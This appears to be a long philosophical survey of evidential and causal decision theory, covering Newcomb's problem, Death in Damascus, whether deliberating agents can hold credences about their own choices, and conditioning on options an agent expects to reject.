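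| | Credence in the million, conditional on the option | Credence in the million, imaged on the option |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9 | 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34 |
| Two-box | 0.07 / 0.70 = 0.1 | 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34 |

In the *Hamlet* example, conditioning corresponds to "if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*", and imaging to "if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*". If supposing an option, in the sense a theory favours, does not change the probabilities of the states, that theory's formula reduces to Savage's.

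Statisticians draw the same distinction when they separate correlation from causal effect. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, does it with structural equations, in which the item on the left causally depends on the items on the right. Sjölander sets out the method using the smoking lesion, but a simple version of Newcomb's problem needs only four equations:

- trait := f₁(ε₁)
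- forecast := f₂(trait, ε₂)
- choice := f₃(trait, ε₃)
- payoff := f₄(forecast, choice)

Each ε stands for whatever else affects that item, and a full set of ε values represents one agent. To find out what would happen if she chose a, we delete the third equation and replace "choice" with a in the fourth. The equation for the forecast doesn't change, so neither does the forecast.

Writing A for the choice and U for the payoff, we can now define two averages. E(U|A=a) is the average payoff among the agents who actually choose a. E(U(a)) is the average payoff if everyone's choice were set to a, whatever they would have chosen themselves. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this second average as E(U|do(a)). If 30% of a population would one-box and the predictor is right about 90% of each group, the averages are:

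| | E(U\|A=a) | E(U(a)) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $900,000 | $340,000 |
| Two-box | $101,000 | $341,000 |

These averages are facts about a population, and an agent may be wrong about them. Sjölander therefore gives each agent her own model of the situation. An evidential agent maximises her estimate of the first average, and a causal agent maximises her estimate of the second.

### Bad news that helps

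An option can make a good outcome more likely while also being evidence that the outcome won't happen. In an example from Konek and Levinstein, you wake up on a roof with a rifle and no memory of who you are. A despot is about to speak in the square below, and three government snipers are taking aim. You might be a scatterbrained vigilante, or you might be a patsy the government put there to take the blame. If you have the nerve to shoot, you are probably the vigilante. But in that case the despot's guards have almost certainly found out about your plan and added security.

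Each of the three government snipers has a 20% chance of hitting the despot if there is extra security and a 90% chance if there isn't. Your chance is 1% with extra security and 75% without it. With extra security, the probability that all three snipers miss is 0.8³ = 0.512, and if you fire too, the probability that everyone misses is 0.512 × 0.99 = 0.507. So your shot raises the chance of a hit from about 48.8% to 49.3% (the paper gives rough figures of 48% and 49%). Without extra security, it raises the chance from 99.9% to 99.98%.

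Some invented credences show how the two theories can disagree. Suppose you think extra security is 90% likely if you shoot and 30% likely if you don't. Then your credence that the despot will die is about 0.54 conditional on shooting and 0.85 conditional on not shooting, so shooting is bad news if you want him dead. But if you are equally likely to shoot or not, your unconditional credence in extra security is 0.6. If you use that figure for both options, the chance that he dies is 69.6% if you shoot and 69.2% if you don't. Causal decision theory therefore recommends shooting, which slightly raises the chance of his death with or without extra security.

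An evidentialist could use the tickle defence again here. Once you notice that your hand is steady and you have the nerve, you already have the bad news, and pulling the trigger may not add to it. The sniper case is therefore more useful for illustrating how the theories differ than for deciding between them.

A story by John Pollock, which Neal discusses, poses a harder problem for the evidentialist. The predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a gene, one variant of which is correlated with one-boxing and the other with two-boxing. After the boxes have been filled, you are unexpectedly offered a test that reveals which variant you have. Once you know your variant, you also know what is in the opaque box, so your choice is no longer evidence of either. According to both evidential and causal decision theory, you should then take both boxes, whichever variant you have. Pollock infers that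 you should take both even without the test.

The evidential formula can even imply that you should refuse the test when it is free. Suppose you think the two variants are equally likely, and that taking the test wouldn't be evidence of either. With the test, you will take both boxes and expect 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000. Without it, and with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, you can one-box and expect $900,000. Ahmed answers that you face different problems before and after the test, because your choice is a symptom of what is in the box only while you don't know the result. Assuming that this makes no practical difference would beg the question against him. His position is consistent, but it implies that not knowing the result could be worth $399,000 to you.

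### Bets on the past

Ahmed has his own cases against causal decision theory, and one of them, which Kment discusses, is a good deal harder for causal theorists than Newcomb's problem. You can raise your arm or not. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything you do, and that you can't influence either. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that you won't raise your arm. The payoffs are:

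| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

P is about the past, so causal decision theory uses the same credence p in both rows. Raising your arm has an expected value of 11p − 1 dollars and not raising it has an expected value of 11p − 10 dollars, so the theory favors raising it by $9 at every value of p. But you are certain to lose $1 if you raise your arm, because P must then be false, and certain to win $1 if you don't, because P must then be true.

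The causal theory implies that you should raise your arm because it gives weight to the $10 prize, which you could win only by doing something that the past and the laws had ruled out. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, by contrast, all four outcomes are possible. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down, and proposes a hybrid theory. An agent should evaluate her options evidentially on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her action, and causally on the assumption that they don't. She should then average the two evaluations, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. Joyce and other philosophers have defended the causal theory against Ahmed's objection.

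### Credences that move while she decides

The causal formula uses the agent's current credences in the dependency hypotheses, and these can change as she learns what she is inclined to do. Such changes don't affect what she should do in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better at any credence, or in the sniper's case, where shooting helps on either hypothesis. But Andy Egan described an assassin for whom pulling the trigger is evidence of a brain lesion that ruins her aim. Her shot is worth taking only if she doesn't have the lesion, so what she should do depends on a credence that changes as she decides.

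Death in Damascus, the problem Tereza faced earlier, is the standard example. In the original version, which Gibbard and Harper took from literature, a man faces it instead. Suppose surviving is worth 100 to him, fleeing to Aleppo lowers his utility by 20, and Death is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 100 |
| Flee | 80 | −20 |

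Let q be his credence that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 100q and fleeing is worth 80 − 100q. If he is sure that he will stay, q is 0.1, so staying is worth 10 and fleeing 70. If he is sure that he will flee, q is 0.9, so fleeing is worth −10 and staying 90. Whichever option he settles on, the other looks much better. The evidential theory doesn't have this problem. On that theory, staying is worth 10 and fleeing −10, so he should stay.

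One possible way out is Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent grows more confident that he will take whichever option currently has the higher expected value. If f is the man's credence that he will flee, then q = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.8f. If he starts at f = 0.5, staying is worth 50 and fleeing 30, so he leans towards staying. If f then falls to 0.25, staying is worth 30 and fleeing 50, so he leans back towards fleeing. If he adjusts gradually enough, he settles at f = 0.375, where q is 0.4 and both options are worth 40.

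It isn't obvious what he should do when he gets there. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes from the singer Edith Piaf the maxim that a rational person should never be able to predict that they will regret what they decide. If the man simply stays or simply flees, he can predict that he will regret it. Arntzenius would have him make a mixed decision, which means choosing probabilities for his options instead of choosing one of them. If he decides to flee with a probability of 0.375, neither city looks better than the other, and he seems to have nothing to regret.

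Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this relies on a mistake in the arithmetic. For example, an animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. A friend offers you a $100 bet on Tim's species, but you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Each bet would be fair by itself, so the average of their expected values is zero. But the brothers are the same species, so you are certain to lose. You can't just average the expected values of two bets if whatever decides which one you make is correlated with which one would win.

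The same objection applies to the mixed decision if Death can foresee its outcome. The man then has only a 0.1 probability of surviving, whichever city he ends up in. The mixed decision is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.375 × 20 = 2.5, while simply staying is still worth 40 at his current credences, so he has something to regret after all. The averaging is correct if he tosses a coin that Death can't predict, but nothing in the original story guarantees him such a coin.

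Plommer tentatively prefers a proposal of Joyce's. On this account, the man's credence ends up at 0.375 once he has used all the information he can get just by deliberating; he doesn't choose that figure. He is then indifferent between the options and may take either. He may regret his choice as soon as he has made it, but Joyce denies that this makes the choice irrational. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object to both proposals because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

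Another suggestion, from Gallow and David Barnett, is to compare how much worse each option is than the alternative if the man decides on it. If he decides to stay, staying is worse than fleeing by 60. If he decides to flee, fleeing is worse than staying by 100. So he should stay. But Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer have argued that solutions to decision instability are hard to reconcile with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists instability as an open problem for the theory.

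### Prediction by simulation

Many people are most drawn to one-boxing when the predictor is almost never wrong, and Neal argues that causal decision theory supports one-boxing in that case. Sorting people into categories can give fairly good predictions, but 99.99% accuracy allows only one mistake in 10,000. Some people's choices will depend on whether they recall a particular memory, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal thinks that to predict those choices, the predictor must simulate the people's thoughts in detail, along with the room they are sitting in.

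Neal assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which a simulation that detailed would itself be conscious. It would have the same thoughts as you, so as you deliberate, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice determines what the predictor puts in the real box. The table shows what the real participant receives in each case:

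| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are simulated; the real you takes one box | You are simulated; the real you takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If you are real, taking one box costs $1,000. If you are simulated, it gains the real participant $1,000,000. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the advantage of one-boxing is

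0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

One-boxing comes out ahead whenever your credence that you are the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001, so it need not be anywhere near one half. Neal also assumes that, as the simulation, you would care what happens to the real participant. If you wouldn't, the argument fails and the causal theory recommends two-boxing as usual. But at even odds, one-boxing comes out ahead as long as you value the real participant's money at more than a thousandth of your own.

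The other assumptions matter more. If the simulation isn't conscious and you know that you are, you can be sure that you are real, and Neal agrees that you should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories. Such a simulation also may not be possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and Neal suspects that even a very good copy would sometimes choose differently from the original. A program running on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy and run in advance, but Neal regards that as a different problem. Finally, the predictor only has to predict one yes-or-no choice per person. If nearly all the participants had firm views about Newcomb's problem, it might do so very accurately without anything close to a simulation.

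Even if all the assumptions hold, Neal's conclusion is compatible with Sobel's view that perfect accuracy makes no difference. Sobel assumed that the agent's choice has no influence on what is in the box. In Neal's scenario she can't be sure of that, because she might be the simulation whose choice determines whether the million goes in. The causal theory recommends taking one box there for its usual kind of reason, because doing so might bring about the million. Neal admits that this uncertainty arguably breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem, in which the participant knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes.

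## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own options

The agent in Newcomb's problem who was 30% confident that she would one-box had a credence about her own choice while she was still making it, and some philosophers think she shouldn't have. Wolfgang Spohn argued this in 1977, and Itzhak Gilboa, Huw Price and Isaac Levi have defended versions of the view. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, she lacks one of the numbers the ratio formula uses to calculate her credence in the million conditional on one-boxing.

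### What the thesis rules out

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two claims. The weak thesis is that an agent who is making a choice doesn't give any of her options a credence of 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which is the controversial one, is that she doesn't give them any credences at all.

The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction is easier to believe once its limits are clear. It applies only to the agent's own credences about the choice she is now making. Her friends can have credences about what she will order tonight, and she can have credences about what she will order next Tuesday. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) also allows her to be certain that she will take one of her options, as long as she isn't certain which. Levi thinks that credences about her options can be coherent, but that she can't use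 them to calculate expected values and that they don't otherwise help her decide.

But the thesis has consequences for much more than her options. Suppose an event E is more likely, by her lights, if she takes option A than if she doesn't. As Rabinowicz points out, the probability rules then give

C(A) = [C(E) − C(E|not A)] / [C(E|A) − C(E|not A)].

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.34 that the million is in the box. If her credence in the million is 0.9 conditional on one-boxing and 0.1 conditional on two-boxing, her credence that she will one-box has to be (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.3. So if she keeps the two conditional credences but lacks any credence, even zero, that she will one-box, she can't have a credence in the million either.

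Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, finds it hard to accept that a deliberating agent can't assign probabilities to her own options in ordinary cases. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. The thesis implies that you can't have any credence that she will worry until you decide. Its defenders can accept this, but it means that gaps in a person's credences are very common.

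### Bets on one's own choice

One of Spohn's arguments relies on a traditional way of measuring credence. If you would be equally happy to buy or sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200, your betting rate is 90/200, so your credence that it will win is 0.45. For small sums, only the ratio of price to prize should matter.

Suppose you are choosing between red wine, which is worth 10 to you, and white wine, which is worth 14. Someone offers you a bet that you will choose red. The table uses Rabinowicz's prices and prizes, with invented values for the wines:

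| | Choose red | Choose white |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 10 | 14 |
| Bet on red that costs 10 and pays 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Bet on red that costs 4 and pays 6 | 12 | 10 |

Both bets cost two thirds of the prize. An onlooker who is 80% confident that you will choose red should be willing to buy either, and one who is 50% confident should refuse both. But you should buy the first and choose red, which gets you 15, and refuse the second and choose white, which gets you 14. Your decision depends on the net gain from winning, which has to be more than 4 to make red the better choice. No betting rate could account for both decisions. If credences are betting rates, you therefore have no credence that you will choose red.

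Rabinowicz objects that this assumes you will choose red if you buy the first bet. If you gave yourself only an even chance of doing so, buying it would be worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 4 = 9.5, and you would do better to refuse it and have the white. Spohn's argument seems to work only if you are certain that you will choose rationally. That certainty conflicts with the weak thesis if you can work out which choice is rational.

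A more cautious version of the argument avoids this problem. It says that the offer of a large enough bet on red makes you more likely to choose red, so your response can't measure how likely you thought it was beforehand. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes that credences aren't always betting rates. In Hájek's example, you are very confident that you will fall asleep tonight, but if you stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, you might lie awake worrying about it. That doesn't show that you had no credence before the offer. Similarly, a bet on what you will drink next Tuesday would give you a reason to drink it, yet Levi agrees that you can have credences about what you will drink then.

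There may even be a kind of bet that doesn't interfere with the choice. Rabinowicz imagines that you commit to either buying or selling a bet on red. The other party decides which, and you have no idea what they will decide. Suppose your credence in red is 0.6 and the prize is 10. At a price of 6, buying and selling are both worth 0. At a price of 5, buying is worth 1 and selling −1, so you will refuse the commitment if you judge it by its worst case. Only the price that matches your credence is acceptable. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what the other party will do, and doesn't expect this to be a practical way of measuring option-credences.

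### Levi's argument from certainty

Levi treats choosing a wine and betting on which wine you will choose as parts of a single choice. Suppose you can choose red or white, and a bet on white pays 5. At any price below 5, buying the bet and choosing white is better than just choosing white, and at exactly 5 you break even on the bet. Your betting rate for white is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, you are certain that you will choose white. But on Levi's view, you can't choose an option that you are certain you won't take, so red is no longer available and there is nothing left for the principles of rational choice to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that you have credences about which option you will choose.

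Rabinowicz replies that only the combination of the bet and the white wine is attractive. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Levi answers that such doubts don't arise here, because buying the bet and choosing white is one of your options, and you can simply take it.

That seems a fair answer to the driving example, but it also suggests why the betting rate is 1. You would pay the full 5 because you can make sure you win, so the price you would pay is little evidence of how likely you were to choose white before anyone offered you the bet. Levi accepts that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates.

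Hájek objects to other steps in the argument. A rational person can doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain that she will, she may not yet know what the rational choice is, since working that out is a large part of deliberation. An ideal agent who saw the answer at once wouldn't need to deliberate. A person can also be certain that she won't do something she is able to do, as when she is sure she will choose the white wine but could still pick up the red.

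### Whether option-credences do any work

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't mention bets. An agent should choose the option she likes best, and how much she likes an option depends on what she thinks it would lead to and how much she wants those results. Her credence that she will choose it makes no difference, so nobody could work out that credence from her choices or preferences. Spohn concludes that such credences have no place in a model of decision-making.

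Joyce agrees with much of this. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his view that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But Joyce thinks we need option-credences to explain how an agent's decisions lead to her actions. To see an act as under her control, she must be certain that she will do it if she decides to, and Joyce thinks she can't have that conditional credence without credences in the decision and the act. Liu and Price point out that one can reject this last step. In 1929, Frank Ramsey thought it obvious that someone could have a degree of belief in p given q without having a definite degree of belief in q.

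Rabinowicz asks why an agent should give up her option-credences, even if they are useless. Suppose that yesterday she had good evidence that she would probably choose red. She still remembers the evidence today, and starting to deliberate doesn't cast doubt on it. Such credences could also save her effort. If an option looks unattractive and she is unlikely to take it, she has little reason to spend long thinking about it.

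Hájek argues that the main purpose of credences is to represent uncertainty, and someone who is deliberating is usually uncertain about what she will do. She can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Suppose she is choosing between jobs at two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. It seems natural for her to become more confident that she will take that job, even if she hasn't finished deliberating.

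Some theories also use option-credences directly. Skyrms models deliberation largely as changes in them, and Khan (2023) uses them as evidence about the state of the world. In game theory, the usual account of correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through signals, gives each player probabilities for her own actions as well as everyone else's. Trembling-hand equilibrium, another solution concept, includes each player's probability of choosing an action by mistake.

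Defenders of the thesis can do without some of these assumptions. Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which implies that each player knows she is rational. Rabinowicz thinks that in one-shot games it is usually enough for each player to believe that the others are rational, that they believe this of everyone else, and so on. He is less sure how to replace the shared prior probabilities that the economist Robert Aumann used to argue for correlated equilibrium.

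Random choices are harder for the defenders to explain. Suppose you like both wines equally and let a fair coin decide. Hájek thinks you should then be 50% confident that you will have the red. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) defends the ban on option-credences by arguing that such a probability is about the randomising device. But if you are 50% confident that the coin will land heads, and sure that you will have the red if and only if it does, you seem committed to being 50% confident that you will have the red.

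### Choosing and forecasting

Many people find the thesis appealing because they feel that if you are really making up your mind, you can't treat your choice as something to forecast. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says he will gamble it away. He agrees that he could put it to better use, but insists that he is only making a prediction, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. Something is clearly wrong with his attitude, because he treats his own conduct as if it weren't up to him. But his mistake may be letting the forecast replace a decision, not having a forecast at all.

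*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives a different example. A machine predicts what Bob will do next, and Bob will do the opposite of whatever it tells him. Bob could also make the predictions himself, if he is good at predicting his own actions and inclined to defy his own forecasts. This is a problem for confident forecasts, but if Bob thinks he is equally likely to do either of two things, he has nothing to defy. The example therefore seems to support, at most, the weak thesis.

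Price argues that from the agent's own point of view there is no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek finds this odd, because the agent usually has more evidence than anyone else. She and her friends all know how she has chosen before, but only she can notice a slight inclination towards the red wine. If her friends can have credences about her choice without denying that she is a free agent, she should be able to as well.

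Joyce draws a different lesson from the agent's freedom. He accepts that she has credences about her own options, but holds that her beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. If she becomes certain that she has decided on the red wine, that makes it true, so this credence, unlike her others, needn't follow the earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, uses this freedom to defend Newcomb problems as real counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

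Liu and Price ask why an agent should be allowed to ignore evidence about a belief just because the belief is self-fulfilling. If a coin has "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other, whichever sentence ends up on top will be true. But we can still have evidence about the result before the toss, and we have no excuse for ignoring it. They think something other than self-fulfillment must explain why an agent can ignore evidence about her own choice when she deliberates.

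### The argument from transparency

In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price find the explanation in Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory. If they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window. You answer a question about your own mind by thinking about the weather, which is why philosophers call such questions transparent. Moran thinks the same is true of "What am I going to do now?", which you normally answer by considering what there is most reason to do.

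Suppose the owner of a bed and breakfast asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. But if she asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order it this morning, the second question repeats the first, because you come to know what you will order by deciding.

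This also gives Liu and Price a reply to one of Hájek's main objections. Hájek objects that if the thesis is true, your credence that you will have red wine vanishes when you start deliberating and reappears when you stop. Neither change comes from conditionalizing on new evidence, which is how credences are supposed to change. Liu and Price reply that real people often have gaps like this. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it until she found new evidence at lunch, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, and she doesn't have a new figure yet.

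The two cases aren't quite alike, because Miss Marple has learned something and the person choosing a wine need not have. Liu and Price recognise this difference and use transparency to explain it.

Their version of the thesis is narrower than Hájek's target. They rule out a credence that you base on evidence about yourself and use while you are making the decision, but they allow one that comes from earlier, tentative deliberation. A credence of the second kind is much like the gradually strengthening intention in Joyce's theory, so they regard Joyce's disagreement with Levi as largely verbal. On their view, the agent in Newcomb's problem can be 30% confident that she will one-box if the figure describes how far she currently leans towards one-boxing, but not if she takes it from a survey of people like her. The ratio formula would work equally well with either figure, so the argument from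 transparency doesn't show that the formula lacks the probability it needs.

### Resolutions that are hard to keep

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that Hájek has missed the best version of the thesis because his examples are too easy. If you decide to have red wine, for example, you will almost certainly have it. In a harder case from Berislav Marušić, you are thinking about running a marathon but have kept only 30% of your past exercise resolutions. You would be going against the evidence if you believed you would stick to the training, but if you believe you probably won't, it is hard to see how you can sincerely resolve to do it.

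Suppose instead that you would have no trouble with the training, but you have only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on your running in either case, but only the training is up to you. Vavova thinks treating the two figures alike would be a mistake that could make you fail. The same problem arises for a woman considering a career in philosophy who knows how many women leave the field.

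Vavova thinks you should still take the figures into account. Someone who wants to give up smoking should know how hard it is so that she can plan for it. So deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. Vavova sketches two ways this could work. Your confidence of success might exceed the 30% chance, though this breaks the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Or you might accept the 30% figure but hold it less firmly than you would for a lottery.

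Both proposals let you have a credence that you will succeed. Vavova is closer to Hájek than to Levi on the point that matters for the ratio formula. The marathon also differs from a choice of wine because you make the resolution now, but whether you keep it depends on what you choose over the following months. Levi already allows credences about future choices.

### What each theory needs

The main theories need different credences, so the thesis affects some much more than others:

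| Theory | Credences it uses | Does it need option-credences? |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's | Unconditional credences in states that are independent of the options | No |
| Jeffrey's original theory | Credences in all propositions, including acts | Yes |
| Evidential theory with basic conditional credences | C(S\|A) | No |
| Lewis's causal theory | C(K) | Not in the formula, but C(K) can imply them |
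| Skyrms's model of deliberation | Credences in the options at each stage | Yes |

If C(A) has no value, the ratio C(A and S)/C(A) can't be used to calculate C(S|A). But the only credences in the formula for V(A) are the conditional ones, C(S|A). If conditional credences are basic, the agent can be 90% confident of the million conditional on one-boxing without having a credence about whether she will one-box. Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic in any case. Rabinowicz requires only that the agent could assign the missing credences without violating the ratio formula. The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 meet this requirement because they are compatible with any credence in one-boxing between 0 and 1.

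An evidentialist who takes this approach still has to say where those figures come from. In Neal's simplified problem, the agent used the ratio formula to get her conditional credence of 0.8 in the million, which meant dividing by 0.5, her credence that she would take one box. If the strong thesis is true, she can't do this calculation while deliberating. She could perhaps do it beforehand and keep the result.

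Levi uses a similar point to argue that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. He describes the predictor's accuracy as the probability of each choice given the forecast. To calculate the probability of each forecast given the choice, the agent needs credences in the forecasts, and these imply credences in her options. But on the usual reading, the accuracy is already the probability of each forecast given her choice, so she doesn't need to calculate it.

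The thesis is more troublesome for causal decision theory, although the causal formula doesn't mention option-credences. Hájek notes that when an agent's options are evidence about the dependency hypotheses, she can't have credences in those hypotheses without having credences in her options. Under the thesis, then, an agent in Newcomb's problem has no value for C(K) and can't calculate the causal value of either option. She can still take both boxes, since that is $1,000 better on every hypothesis she takes seriously. But in Death in Damascus, which option is better depends on how likely the man thinks he is to flee. If he has no credence about that, he can't use causal decision theory to choose. Levi accepts this consequence and thinks we should judge options by the probabilities of their results conditional on taking them.

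Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that in the counterfactual version of causal decision theory, an agent's credences in counterfactuals about her acts become evidential probabilities once she conditionalizes on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent who is 30% confident that she will one-box has a credence of 0.34 that she would get the million if she one-boxed. Once she learns that she has one-boxed, that credence should be 0.9, the same as her earlier credence in the million conditional on one-boxing. If she had no credence in one-boxing while she was deliberating, she can't use the ratio formula to get from 0.34 to 0.9.

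## Conditioning on an option the agent expects to reject

Before an agent in Newcomb's problem chooses, she supposes that she takes one box and asks how well things would then go. Afterward, she knows she has taken it. Bayesian reasoning uses the same conditional credence in both cases, which works as long as she thinks she might take the option. If she is certain that she won't, the ratio formula for that credence divides by zero. If she is nearly certain, she may believe that she would take the option only if something had gone wrong with her, which can make a good option look terrible.

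### Supposing a choice and learning it

The usual Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalization. If E is everything an agent has just learned, her new credence in any proposition X should equal her old credence in X conditional on E:

C_new(X) = C_old(X|E), provided C_old(E) is greater than 0.

So if an agent who was 30% confident that she would one-box learns only that she has done so, her credence in the million should rise from 0.34 to 0.9. The rule requires what Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, calls rigidity, which here means that learning she has one-boxed doesn't change her credences conditional on one-boxing. Once she is certain that she has one-boxed, her credence in the million equals her credence in it conditional on one-boxing, which is still 0.9 if rigidity holds.

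Rigidity can fail if she learns more than which option she took. Suppose she picks up the opaque box and it feels empty. Her credence in the million should fall well below 0.9, but that doesn't mean the earlier figure was wrong. She should now use her old credence conditional on taking one box *and* finding that it feels empty. She may also learn something about how she came to choose. If she meant to take both boxes but knocked one off the table, the predictor's record with deliberate choices may be very weak evidence about what is in the other.

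### When the credence reaches zero

If e is the agent's credence that she will one-box, her credence in the million is 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e). As she becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, her credences change like this:

| Credence in one-boxing | Credence in one-boxing and the million | Credence in the million | Credence in the million conditional on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
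| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.108 | 0.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.10008 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0/0 |

The last column stays at 0.9 however small e becomes, but is undefined when e is zero. On the evidential formula, one-boxing is therefore worth $900,000 in the first three rows, and its value is undefined in the fourth. An evidentialist who somehow became certain that she would take both boxes could no longer use the formula to show that she is making a mistake.

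Jeffrey's convention assigns a value of 0 to any option the agent is certain to reject. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, objects that this gives every rejected option the same value. Someone who is certain to order the white wine should still be able to say that the red would be better than a shot of petrol. We often justify choices with such comparisons, which express what we think now, not just what we thought before deciding.

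Easwaran is less worried about options that the agent has completely ruled out. He compares conditional probabilities to "if" sentences such as "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which make sense only because we might be wrong about Oswald. A sentence like "if 7 isn't a prime number, then 8 is" is much harder to interpret. In his view, probabilities conditional on acts that the agent didn't perform are irrelevant to decision theory. This is plausible once she has acted. But if she is certain before she acts, her reasons may be bad, and then she needs a way to evaluate the option she has ruled out.

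### Taking conditional credences as basic

The first remedy is to treat conditional credences as basic, which an evidentialist without option-credences has to do anyway. In the theories that Alfréd Rényi and Karl Popper developed in the 1950s, the ratio formula becomes a rule that these credences have to satisfy:

C(X|A) × C(A) = C(X and A).

If C(A) is greater than 0, we can divide by it and get the old formula back. If C(A) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever C(X|A) is, so the agent may have a credence of 0.9 in the million conditional on one-boxing even if she is certain she won't one-box.

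Some good reasons for wanting such a theory have nothing to do with decisions. In an example Easwaran discusses, someone picks a point at random on a globe. The probability that it lies on a given line of longitude is 0, because there are infinitely many lines, all equally likely. But if it lies on that line, the probability that it is in the northern hemisphere is surely one half. Hájek adds that the probability of a proposition conditional on itself should be 1, even if the proposition has no unconditional probability. Economists need something similar for players who have to act after an event to which they had assigned probability 0. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, develops a theory of choice for agents who think that some events of zero probability could still happen.

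Joyce recommends that evidentialists adopt Rényi and Popper's approach. Someone who has irrevocably decided to take both boxes can then still recognise that taking one would be better news. Jeffrey's theory relied on a theorem for deriving an agent's credences and utilities from her preferences. That theorem doesn't cover propositions with zero probability, so Joyce proves a more general one. In infinite cases like the globe, the probability of a hemisphere given a line can also depend on which family of lines we take the line to belong to, but this matters little for a choice between two options.

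The more serious problem is that every possible value of C(X|A) satisfies the rule when C(A) is 0. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can get her figure of 0.9 from what she knows about the predictor. But 0.2 would also be permissible under the theory, and nothing she expects to happen would count against that figure.

### Ruling out certainty

The second remedy is to insist that the agent is never certain of her choice. This is the weak thesis that Rabinowicz distinguished from the ban on option-credences. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang 2020) defends a version of it by dividing an agent into two parts, one that forms beliefs and one that decides. The belief-forming part can inspect the deciding part very carefully, but the deciding part might still change slightly before it acts. The belief-forming part should therefore give every option a positive probability,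 so the ratio formula always yields a conditional probability.

It is reasonable for people to give every option a positive probability, but this is harder to justify for an ideal agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic program in a deterministic world. Only one of the program's options is compatible with an accurate description of that world, so the others have probability 0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to avoid, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If the program knows its own code and inputs, its action follows logically from what it knows.

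Even when an agent is uncertain about what it will do, its uncertainty may be of the wrong kind. Both papers describe an agent that almost always takes one option and would take the other only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose going left is worth 5, going right is worth 10, and damage subtracts 100. The agent has a credence of one in a million that it will go right, all of it in cases where it is damaged. The ratio formula is defined here, and it gives a credence of 1 in damage conditional on going right. The agent therefore values going right at 10 − 100 = −90, and goes left.

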